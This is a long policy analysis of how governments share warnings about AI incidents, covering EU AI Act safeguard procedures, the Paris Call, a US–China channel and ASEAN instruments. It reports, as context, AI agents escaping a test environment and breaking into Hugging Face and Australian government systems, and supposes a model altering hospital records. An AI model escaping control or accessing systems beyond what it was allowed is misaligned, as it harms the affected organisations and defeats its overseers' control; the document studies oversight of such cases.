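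| US federal law | No statute covers such incidents | None | None | No specific provision |

The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 will have little effect until at least December 2027, because the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

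The deadlines of 15 days and two days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign, as OpenAI has. Fortune (2026), reporting on agents that took over a German wiki, attributes them to Article 55, which gives no number of days. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Medicare breach qualified, OpenAI owed the AI Office a report by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Australia. It is doubtful that the breach qualified, since the agent was internal and nobody seems to have suffered serious harm. Even with a report, the AI Office could have given Australia only a general warning, because the two have no known confidentiality arrangement that would let it pass on OpenAI's technical details.

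Foreign governments also find it hard to tell how well the EU's system works. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when, so outsiders cannot check whether the company met its deadline.

Before the president's task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents, American officials had mostly asked about incidents after they happened. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws in the Hugging Face breach, and asked it to preserve its records. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted. Fortune reports that the company also refused to tell Casar and his colleague Pat Ryan whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12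 August, so a full answer by the end of August would have told members of Congress about it at least ten days before Australia heard.

### What the Hugging Face breach exposed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of this a week later, according to Fortune's (2026) account of the company's technical report. Any deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not have started until then.

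In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September, Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes how two reporting regimes handled the breach. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold, which is unsurprising because most of the law's triggers require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. OpenAI notified the EU, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting.

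GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, two of which would widen the duty to report. One adds near misses, and the other adds incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Medicare breach, which became public five days after the brief, involved an internal agent and apparently did no lasting damage, so these two recommendations would extend the duty to a case it does not currently cover.

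GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must keep. OpenAI could find the breach in August only because it still had the records from June. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. These would have helped Services Australia if it had noticed the intruder first, because an agency that finds unexplained access in its logs may not otherwise know whom to contact.

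The brief also proposes piloting safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. The attorneys general's letter illustrates why a company might hesitate to report, since anything it discloses could become evidence against it. But if a safe harbour also covered the injured party's claims, Australia could learn of an incident sooner and lose its remedy. Protecting only the content of an early report, while leaving the company liable for the breach, would avoid most of this problem.

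The remaining two recommendations are independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, and repair plans that regulators check and whose lessons are shared with other developers. Both would help foreign governments judge whether a failure could happen again. But none of the seven recommendations covers warning another country. If California had adopted all of them before June, OpenAI would have reported the Medicare breach to the state's emergency office, which the law does not expressly allow to inform Australia. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to notify the affected organisation and its national cyber security centre directly, in any country, and by letting the authority that receives the report confirm that the developers have done so.

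### How sure should a company be before it warns?

On 13 October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. Two days later, Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

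Lehane had a reasonable argument for caution. He said some governments want a thorough analysis, while others want to know as soon as the company does. A company that reports every suspicion will waste the recipients' time, and a false alarm about a government's systems could cause diplomatic trouble. But if a company has to report only once it is confident, it decides when the duty begins. OpenAI had already identified the Medicare breach in August, and a promise to report on those terms would not have shown Australia that the company was taking too long.

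Two-stage reporting solves much of the problem. A developer sends a short first notice when it has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, says how sure it is, and later sends an analysis or withdraws the notice. Article 73 of the EU AI Act already allows an incomplete first report. Lehane compared the norms AI needs to those for reporting software flaws, and said OpenAI was working with Australia on recommendations for formal reporting protocols.

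OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named in findings from its review, and otherwise publishes a general account, which limits what third countries learn. An embarrassed agency may well choose not to be named. Another government running the same software might not be able to find the same flaw from the general account, so OpenAI or the affected government would need to pass on the technical details privately.

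### The Paris Call

The French presidency published the Paris Declaration of 9 November under another name, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In the full text from the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories make three commitments:

1. **Evaluation.** Alongside the common evaluation framework and the published findings, they will create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and tools.
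2. **Accountability.** Companies will disclose capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.
3. **Warning.** They commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. Governments will also give whistleblowers confidential channels.

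The third commitment addresses the Medicare problem most directly. It covers serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include some of the near misses that GovAI wants companies to report. It applies to warnings between companies and governments, between governments, and between companies. But on the details, the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications, sharing timely information and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so a government could comply without ever sending a warning.

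The official Dutch list of 10 November names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Hugging Face and the company whose agents broke into it therefore both signed. Earlier lists differ. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which relies on the Canadian prime minister's office, names six governments, ten companies (the tenth is Sakana AI) and four civil-society groups. It also reports that the text is open to new signatories.

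Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Australia and Singapore, which had pressed companies for faster warnings that autumn, were not on the list of signatories either.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no sanctions for breaking them. This is a serious weakness for the promises about evaluation and shutdown, since a company could save money by breaking them and few outsiders would know. It matters less for warnings between governments, which usually benefit from receiving them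 and can stop sending them if others stop. The more urgent gap is practical: even if all nine governments are willing to share warnings, they still need to know whom to contact.

Libnanews also reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a top priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A warning system agreed at the G20 would be more likely to cover the United States and China, where most frontier developers work. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Those differences need not prevent a common alert system.

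### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the words of the Chinese foreign ministry. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House described the outcome similarly but used "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". The channel doesn't limit what either country may build, which suits Trump, who has rejected global AI rules.

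The main purpose of a warning between two governments would be to stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents accessed sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A real attacker would also blame a runaway agent after being caught. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything, and if it gave the agent's network addresses, the time of entry and confirmation that the developer had stopped it. The victim's engineers could then check the addresses and time against their own logs.

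A case in October shows how hard such judgements can be. Private investigators with roots in California said they had detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models, and that some agents had browsed in unintended ways but it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution believes Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputations abroad. A government can pass on only what it knows, so a hotline is of little use if companies on either side do not disclose their incidents.

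The two governments left the details for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The White House had not published its own account by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Days before the meeting, the United States had tightened export controls on advanced chips, and China had threatened countermeasures.

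At that point, neither government appears to have said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, had raised both questions before the summit, asking whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The answer determines who should staff the channel, since a treasury official could respond to a crash but would be little help during an intrusion into a power grid. Military officers might understand the intrusion better, but a call from them could alarm the other side.

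Slow progress does not mean that the channel has failed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders' Board of Trade, which followed their May summit, first met only on 13 November. According to the same article, the leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition and a pair of contact offices would be modest enough to agree on there, and neither requires the two countries to settle their dispute over chips.

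### What a working alert needs

An alert between governments needs five things, whether it passes through the Paris group, a US–China hotline or a bilateral agreement.

- **A definition.** The American agencies' definition of a control incident would include both the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, while California's threshold excluded the latter. A broad definition could produce too many reports, given that OpenAI's review spanned billions of runs. Governments could require an immediate alert only when an agent gets into somebody else's system without permission, and collect contained escapes in a periodic summary.
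- **A deadline.** It should run from reasonable suspicion, with a short first notice due within perhaps 24 hours and a fuller report later. States that joined the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents accepted a similar duty to warn others quickly.
- **A named contact.** This should be an office that works around the clock, with a substitute if nobody answers. A national cyber security centre is a better first contact than an AI safety institute, since it can act on an intrusion at night, but it should then bring in the institute.
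- **A secure channel.** OpenAI's e-mail described a flaw that Services Australia had not yet repaired, and the message later reached the press. A channel also needs a legal gateway, so that officials know in advance which company secrets they may send through it.
- **A duty to reply.** The recipient should confirm receipt within hours, and the sender should try another route if it hears nothing. OpenAI's e-mail lay unread for about 35 hours. Between the United States and China, silence could be much more dangerous, because the sender could not tell whether the other side was investigating, ignoring the message or preparing a response.

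With these rules in force, OpenAI would have warned Australia by about 13 August instead of 10 September, and the prime minister's office could have known within a day or two. That would have removed roughly 36 of the 93 days. The other 55 or so passed before OpenAI found the breach. To shorten that period, developers would have to monitor their agents while they run, and governments to notice intruders on their own servers.

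## How does the European Union get its members to rely on one another's AI oversight?

When a European Union member state takes a dangerous AI system off its market under the AI Act, it warns the other 26. If nobody objects in time, they must restrict the system too, even if their own officials never examined it. The method comes from EU law on products such as toys and lifts, where the states share one set of rules and each enforces them in its own market.

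### Who checks what

| Body | What it supervises | Effect on other member states |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Most AI systems on sale or in use in their own country | Others must follow a restriction if nobody objects or the Commission upholds it |
| Notified bodies | Some high-risk systems, before sale | Their certificates count across the Union |
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | General-purpose models, and some systems built on them | Its decisions apply directly |
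| AI Board, with one representative per state | Nothing directly; it advises and coordinates | None |

A market surveillance authority is a regulator that checks products after they go on sale. According to the European Commission, for AI it can demand a company's documentation, datasets and source code, and can propose joint investigations with the Commission. It must also tell the Commission and the other member states what measures it takes and what its risk evaluations find.

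A notified body is a testing organisation that a government has approved to certify products before sale. The approving government reports its choice to the Commission and the other states, which have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not. Article 38 of the *EU AI Act* requires notified bodies to take part in a common group and the Commission to arrange exchanges between the national authorities that approve them.

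Notified bodies will assess only some high-risk AI systems. The list of codes that the European Union added to the Act in July 2026 covers AI in regulated products and, among stand-alone uses, only biometric systems. Companies that sell other high-risk systems, such as hiring software, assess their own compliance. Governments therefore have no outside certificate to rely on for those systems, and the first independent check may come only after a complaint.

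When notified bodies do examine AI, they mostly use procedures from older product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that, as a result, the classification of risks neglects dangers specific to AI. Under the Act, AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component (or the whole product) and the product itself needs an outside check. A product that was harmless before it contained AI may therefore escape the high-risk rules.

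### One withdrawal, followed through

Suppose that in January 2028 an Austrian company starts selling Larch, an invented program that ranks job applicants. Portugal's authority finds that Larch marks down people who have taken long career breaks, most of them women, and that the company never tested for this. It should have, because hiring software is high-risk under the Act.

The duties for this kind of system apply from 2 December 2027, but a system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. If Larch had gone on sale a year earlier, Portugal could not have enforced those duties against the same software.

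The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 79* and *Article 81* pages. The dates assume that Portugal orders the company to correct Larch on 6 March 2028 and that the company does nothing.

| Date in 2028 | Step | Limit in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 March | Portugal evaluates Larch, together with the public body that protects equality rights | None |
| 6 March | Portugal orders a correction and tells the Commission and the other states, because Larch is on sale there too | "Without undue delay" |
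| 27 March | The company's time runs out | At most 15 working days |
| 28 March | Portugal provisionally withdraws Larch from its market and notifies the Commission and the other states | "Without undue delay" |
| 28 June | Last day for another state or the Commission to object | Three months from receipt of the notice |
| 28 September | Last day for the Commission to decide, if somebody has objected | Six months from the notice |

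The March notice has to identify the system, its origin and supply chain, the alleged breach, the risk, and the nature and duration of Portugal's measure. It also has to include the company's arguments, so the other authorities hear both sides. Portugal must say which kind of fault it found, such as failure to meet the high-risk requirements, shortcomings in the technical standards or a breach of the Act's transparency rules, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The regulators who were told only that Heron had passed had far less information to judge by.

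If nobody objects by 28 June, 114 days after Portugal's first order, the law treats Portugal's withdrawal as justified, and every other authority must restrict Larch without undue delay. In the meantime, employers in Vienna or Warsaw can keep using Larch unless their own authorities act on the early warning of 6 March.

Suppose Austria objects because its own tests found no such effect and it suspects that Portuguese employers chose poor settings. The Commission consults Portugal and the company, then decides whether the Portuguese measure is justified. If it is, all member states, including Austria, must restrict Larch. If it isn't, Portugal must lift the withdrawal. The decision may come 206 days after the first order, or even later, since Article 81 attaches no consequence to missing the deadline.

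Portugal, Austria or the company could then challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. The company could also contest the original order in a Portuguese court, which can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Act.

If the case involved a practice that the Act bans outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, the time limits would shrink to 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision. If Larch's maker had followed an official technical standard that turned out to be defective, the Commission would also have to open a procedure on the standard itself. A finding in Portugal could then change what every maker of hiring software has to do.

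Authorities can act against a system even if it meets all the requirements. Under Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, Portugal could order the company to remove a danger that the rules do not cover.

### When the AI Office is in charge

Portugal could not have withdrawn Larch if the same company, or another company in its group, had also developed the general-purpose model underneath. The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole authority over such systems, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The amendments left national authorities in charge of systems built on a developer's own model in several sensitive areas: regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain uses by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions.

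Portugal would instead have to ask the AI Office to act, stating the facts and the rules it thinks the company has broken. The office has four months to say whether it will open a case. If it does, it must keep Portugal informed of major developments, though without confidential details. It also has to warn a national authority before taking a system off that country's market.

National courts have to rely on the AI Office too. When the office needs a judge's permission to inspect a company's premises, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive. The judge may not demand the case file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the office's decision was lawful.

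National authorities have no enforcement role of their own for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). French and German regulators therefore have to trust the AI Office's assessment of a frontier model, rather than each other's tests.

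That makes the AI Office's competence crucial, and the office is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in its evaluation unit days before the new powers began. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the amended Act, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this does not override the normal budget procedure, so its funding still depends on each year's budget.

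The office has started by asking companies about safety incidents. In November the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, including where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Three civil-society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, responded to the year's incidents with an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

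Their request also matters for trust between the member states. If the office mostly collects companies' own statements, all 27 governments will be relying on the developers through the office. A government that finds this inadequate can send the office a reasoned request about a system and may be able to go to court if the office refuses, but its national authority cannot take over the case.

### What a duty to notify cannot do

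The Larch procedure gives EU members much of what other governments have to negotiate. Every authority must report its measures to the others, and Article 78 requires them all to protect company secrets. A state that favours its own company can delay the outcome, as Austria might, but the Commission decides the dispute and judges can review its decision.

The law does not ensure that authorities are competent to check one another's findings. When 26 authorities let the three months pass without objecting to Portugal's notice, they may all have studied it and agreed, or they may have had no one to read it. The law treats both cases alike. This saves time when Portugal is right, but their silence adds no evidence that it is.

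The procedure also starts only when an authority restricts a system, so no notice goes out about one that nobody has examined. If each working authority independently had a 5% chance of noticing Larch's fault within a year, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 75% with 27 authorities and 37% with nine. The 5% is invented, and authorities that hear the same complaints are not really independent, but a missing authority in one state still weakens protection in all the others.

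EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and an authority that approves notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both, 12 had done so partly or had bills pending, and six had named neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute. Some have probably caught up since. But on 6 August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor, which left Danes without a national route for complaints.

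CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* found around 2,000 entries on the Commission's first list and concluded that the states had complied with their duty to report. This is hard to reconcile with six states having no authority at all, unless some governments listed existing regulators before giving them powers over AI. CMS warns that such a decentralised system may lead to fragmented regulation. Ireland alone designated some 15 authorities, and according to Euronews (2025) its government considered the country one of the few that were fully ready.

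Having too many authorities can be as awkward as having too few, because Portugal's notice has to reach the official in each country who understands hiring software, and that official may work in a labour inspectorate or a data protection office. The Act addresses this through the European Commission's *Article 70*, which requires each government to choose one of its market surveillance authorities as a single point of contact. This leaves a milder form of the round-the-clock contact problem from the Medicare breach, since the Act does not require the contact to be available at all hours.

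The Commission can take a state to court for failing to designate its AI oversight authorities, but it cannot easily sue one for staffing them badly. Governments have to report every two years on their authorities' funding and staff, which will at least show where the weak points are.

National authorities get to know one another through the AI Board, and officials who meet every few months are more likely to phone each other before they object. The Board had met ten times by 18 November 2026, when the states compared their experiences with market surveillance and banned practices. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein attend as observers, and Moldova gained observer status in June, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The Board has been slow, though, even on its own affairs. Its members could not agree in November 2025 on how to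 elect a chair, according to *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They endorsed rules for an elected two-year chair only a year later.

### Standards that came late

Portugal and Austria could disagree about Larch even if both were impartial and competent. The Act requires companies to examine their data for bias, but it does not specify how many applicants to test or how large a difference is acceptable. The EU leaves such details to technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work on AI through a joint committee called JTC 21.

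A finished standard takes legal effect only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it then gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. Portugal would then have to show why Larch breaks the law despite following the standard. The standard gives both countries a common measure, as the AI safety institutes' shared test methods are meant to do.

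The Commission first asked for these standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and replaced the request in 2025. The first draft, on companies' quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. In July 2026 the European Union gave the "delayed availability of standards" and the late designation of authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. It is unclear whether the Commission has cited any of the standards since. The Commission's page on the Board lists a guide to the standards' progress and a survey in which national delegations described where they need more or clearer standards.

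Delays in the standards also create extra work for notified bodies. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check by a notified body if it has followed official standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can now skip that check only if it has also followed standards, or substitute specifications that the Commission may issue, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without these standards or specifications, many manufacturers would need a notified body at the same time.

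To avoid a queue, the amendments let bodies that already certify products under the older laws assess AI as well, provided that an earlier assessment covered their independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028, and the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August that year. Bodies seeking approval under both the Act and a product law can submit one application where the product law allows it. Relying on earlier approvals saves time, but those approvals examined the bodies' knowledge of products such as lifts and may not have examined their knowledge of machine learning.

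### What nobody has tried yet

The safeguard procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but most of the rules it is meant to enforce do not apply yet. A case like Larch cannot arise before December 2027. No Commission decision under Article 81 appears to be public, and given the procedure's three- and six-month time limits, there has hardly been time for an ordinary one.

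The first real case may therefore concern a banned practice. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and the short deadlines apply. Such a case would be an easy test of trust, because few governments will defend such an app. It would show whether notices arrive and whether 27 authorities can act within weeks, but it would reveal little about how states handle an honest disagreement over a hiring program.

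The older product laws offer some reassurance, because authorities have sent each other similar notices about machines and toys for many years. Officials in Vienna can buy the same toy that failed in Lisbon and test it themselves. Larch is harder to retest, because it may behave differently with another employer's settings and its maker can change it overnight. If the company releases a new version in May, Austria may be testing software that Portugal never saw. The notice has to identify the system, but unless authorities read this to include the exact version and settings, they could spend six months arguing over results from two different versions or setups.

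### Test bodies outside the Union

Article 39 allows the EU to accept a foreign testing organisation in place of one of its own notified bodies. The European Commission's *Article 39* page sets two conditions:

1. The EU has concluded an agreement with the country under whose law the organisation was established.
2. The organisation meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies, which cover matters such as independence, competence and confidentiality, or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

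According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, the provision is meant to help countries recognise each other's test results, in line with the EU's world trade commitments. Because the AI Act covers anyone who sells AI in the Union, wherever they are based, a Japanese or Canadian manufacturer would save time if a laboratory at home could certify its products. The EU already has mutual recognition agreements with Japan, Canada, Switzerland, the United States and others, but these cover listed product sectors and were not written for the Act.

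Article 39 has applied since August 2025, and no organisation appears to have been accepted under it. The Commission has had little reason to hurry, because most notified bodies inside the Union have not yet been approved for AI and the duties they would check take effect more than a year from now. Meanwhile, a foreign laboratory can open a subsidiary in a member state and seek approval there, or work as a subcontractor for a notified body, which remains responsible for the result.

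None of this would help the institute that tested Heron, because notified bodies certify high-risk systems, while the AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Article 39 does not require the office to accept a foreign institute's evaluation. The office could give a British or Singaporean result whatever weight it chose, as any other government could.

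## What can regions without a common legislature do?

The European procedure for a system like Larch works because 27 states share one law, a Commission that settles disputes and a court that can overrule the Commission. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no equivalent. Its 11 members decide by consensus, and each uses its own law to carry out what it has agreed to. If Malaysia took Larch off its market, the other ten could leave it on sale, and none would have to explain why. The African Union can adopt treaties, but a treaty binds only those of its 55 members that ratify it.

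### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

In early 2025, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced plans for a regional safety network, according to *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks*, a commentary from the think tank ISIS Malaysia. ASEAN's leaders established the ASEAN AI Safety Network by declaration at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025).

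The functions of ASEAN's AI Safety Network are to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation across disciplines and support national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. Members take part voluntarily and the declaration is non-binding, so no member has to send a test result, report an incident or answer another member's question.

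The leaders left it to their digital ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and Malaysia was to bring them a formal proposal. The ministers endorsed the leaders' declaration at their January 2026 meeting in Hanoi. The secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Gobind's statement after the meeting mentioned neither a budget nor an operating plan.

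The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that ASEAN's secretary-general expected the first rollout by early 2026. In late November 2026 there was still no public sign that the network had run a test or sent a warning, and no government appears to have said who pays for it. In the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026), Japan offers help through a partnership programme to build the network's capacity, but the statement includes no sum of money.

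The ministers also gave the network a modest role. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) puts an existing group of officials, the Working Group on AI Governance, in charge of AI cooperation and describes the network as one of its supporting mechanisms. The declaration's examples of joint work are sharing best practices on AI infrastructure, exploring uses of AI, and setting up sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The list is open-ended but doesn't include incident reports or test results.

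### Four instruments and one incident

Suppose Heron alters patient records at a private hospital in Penang, Malaysia. Its developer has an office in Singapore, Singapore's institute tested the model after its release, and hospitals in Bangkok are about to buy it. Besides the network, ASEAN has three instruments that governments might use to share some of the information.

| Instrument | Status in November 2026 | Whom it binds | What it could carry |
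|---|---|---|---|
| Model contractual clauses | Approved in 2021 | Companies that put them in a contract | The hospital's logs, to the developer |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed; due to take effect in May 2027 | Member states | Possibly the logs; probably not the institute's transcripts |
| Regional computer emergency response team | Facility opened in October 2024 | No known duty to send alerts | A warning about the break-in |
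| AI Safety Network | Declared in October 2025; not visibly operating | Nobody | General lessons and test methods |

The model contractual clauses are template terms for sending personal data abroad. A joint ASEAN-EU guide compares them with the EU's standard clauses, and in ASEAN's *2024 Singapore Declaration* (2024) the ministers named it among the guidelines that would strengthen trust. The Penang hospital could use the clauses to send its logs to Singapore. But the clauses are contracts between companies, so they would not help Malaysia's health ministry warn Thailand's.

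The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. Ministers signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that it covers data flows, cybersecurity and AI, and takes effect 180 days after signing. That would be 13 May 2027.

A binding agreement can cover AI without requiring anyone to share safety information. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade undersecretary, said in September that ASEAN's agreements on AI typically fall under economic and technical cooperation, which usually means training workers. Members would negotiate specific projects only after the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) took effect, according to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026).

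The e-commerce chapter of ASEAN's older trade agreement with Australia and New Zealand (DFAT, *Chapter 10 Electronic Commerce*) does not apply to information that a government holds or processes, except for open government data. If DEFA has a similar exclusion, its rules on data flows could cover the private hospital's logs but not the Singaporean institute's transcripts or a Malaysian regulator's file.

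DEFA's flexibility may matter more than its data rules. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that countries that are ready can start an initiative and others can join later. He gave the example of a group that eases data flows in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand might use this approach to exchange reports of AI incidents in hospitals without waiting for the other eight members.

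The regional computer emergency response team, or CERT, is the best fit for an urgent warning. A CERT collects and passes on information about cyberattacks, and nearly every country has a national one. The Hanoi declaration calls for the regional team to enable "timely cross-border information sharing" and joint incident response. Heron got past an access control, so Malaysia's team could treat the event as an intrusion and tell its counterparts which model version did it and how. The channel would work less well for an AI system that gave patients dangerous advice, because that would not involve an intrusion.

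### Why cyber alerts moved faster

Part of the answer is that ASEAN's cooperation on cybersecurity is older than its cooperation on AI. The *Cybersecurity Cooperation Strategy 2026–2030* (ASEAN, 2026) traces the cybersecurity work to a 2016 programme. The regional CERT's facility opened eight years later, while the AI network is barely a year old.

Cyber officials also had counterparts to call. The regional CERT links national teams that already existed, and its members have spent years training together. By July 2025, a Japanese-supported centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials, and a Singaporean centre had trained another 2,033. Most ASEAN members have no AI safety institute, so a warning about AI might not reach anyone whose job is to act on it.

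Cyber alerts are also easier to check than test results, because a national team can search its own logs for an attacker's network address within minutes.

Cyber warnings are also usually less embarrassing for another government than warnings about AI systems. The attacker is often a criminal gang that every member wants to stop, whereas an AI warning names a company, perhaps one that a neighbour is courting for investment. Shared losses have also brought the region's banks together. In November their associations agreed to hold workshops on fraud information twice a year instead of once, and to draw up a roadmap for a common AI governance baseline, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026). The workshops are not an alert system, but people who attend will know whom to contact.

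ASEAN reports that its members had completed 17 of the 19 initiatives in their previous cybersecurity strategy by June 2025. One of the two unfinished initiatives was a framework for coordinating the protection of critical infrastructure, which requires more of governments than training does. ASEAN also reports that the CERTs' information exchange mechanism exists, but its strategy includes no figures on how many alerts have passed through it or how quickly.

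### What stands in the way

ASEAN's strategy includes a table of laws on data protection and critical infrastructure in nine member states, leaving out Myanmar and Timor-Leste. Eight of the nine have passed a data protection law, and Cambodia has a draft. Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines were still working on critical infrastructure bills. A government that sends a confidential file therefore cannot assume that the recipient has a law to protect it.

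Expertise is also uneven. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports that a regional study found gaps in institutional capacity and cybersecurity preparedness. ISIS Malaysia adds that governments with little experience of AI may not recognise its harms, and so would have no incidents to report. Information would then flow mostly from Singapore to the other members, which is a poor basis for reciprocity. In return, though, the other members can offer reports of how models behave in their hospitals and offices, and native speakers to judge the models' answers.

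The Treaty of Amity and Cooperation of 1976 commits ASEAN's members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. In a summit statement in May 2026, the treaty's fiftieth year, the leaders called it the "foundational code of conduct" for relations between states in the region (ASEAN, 2026). Governments can still volunteer their own findings, but the principle makes it awkward for them to inspect each other's evaluators, and a report on software that a neighbour's police use could cause a diplomatic quarrel. Members could most easily start by sharing findings on commercial products that several of them have bought.

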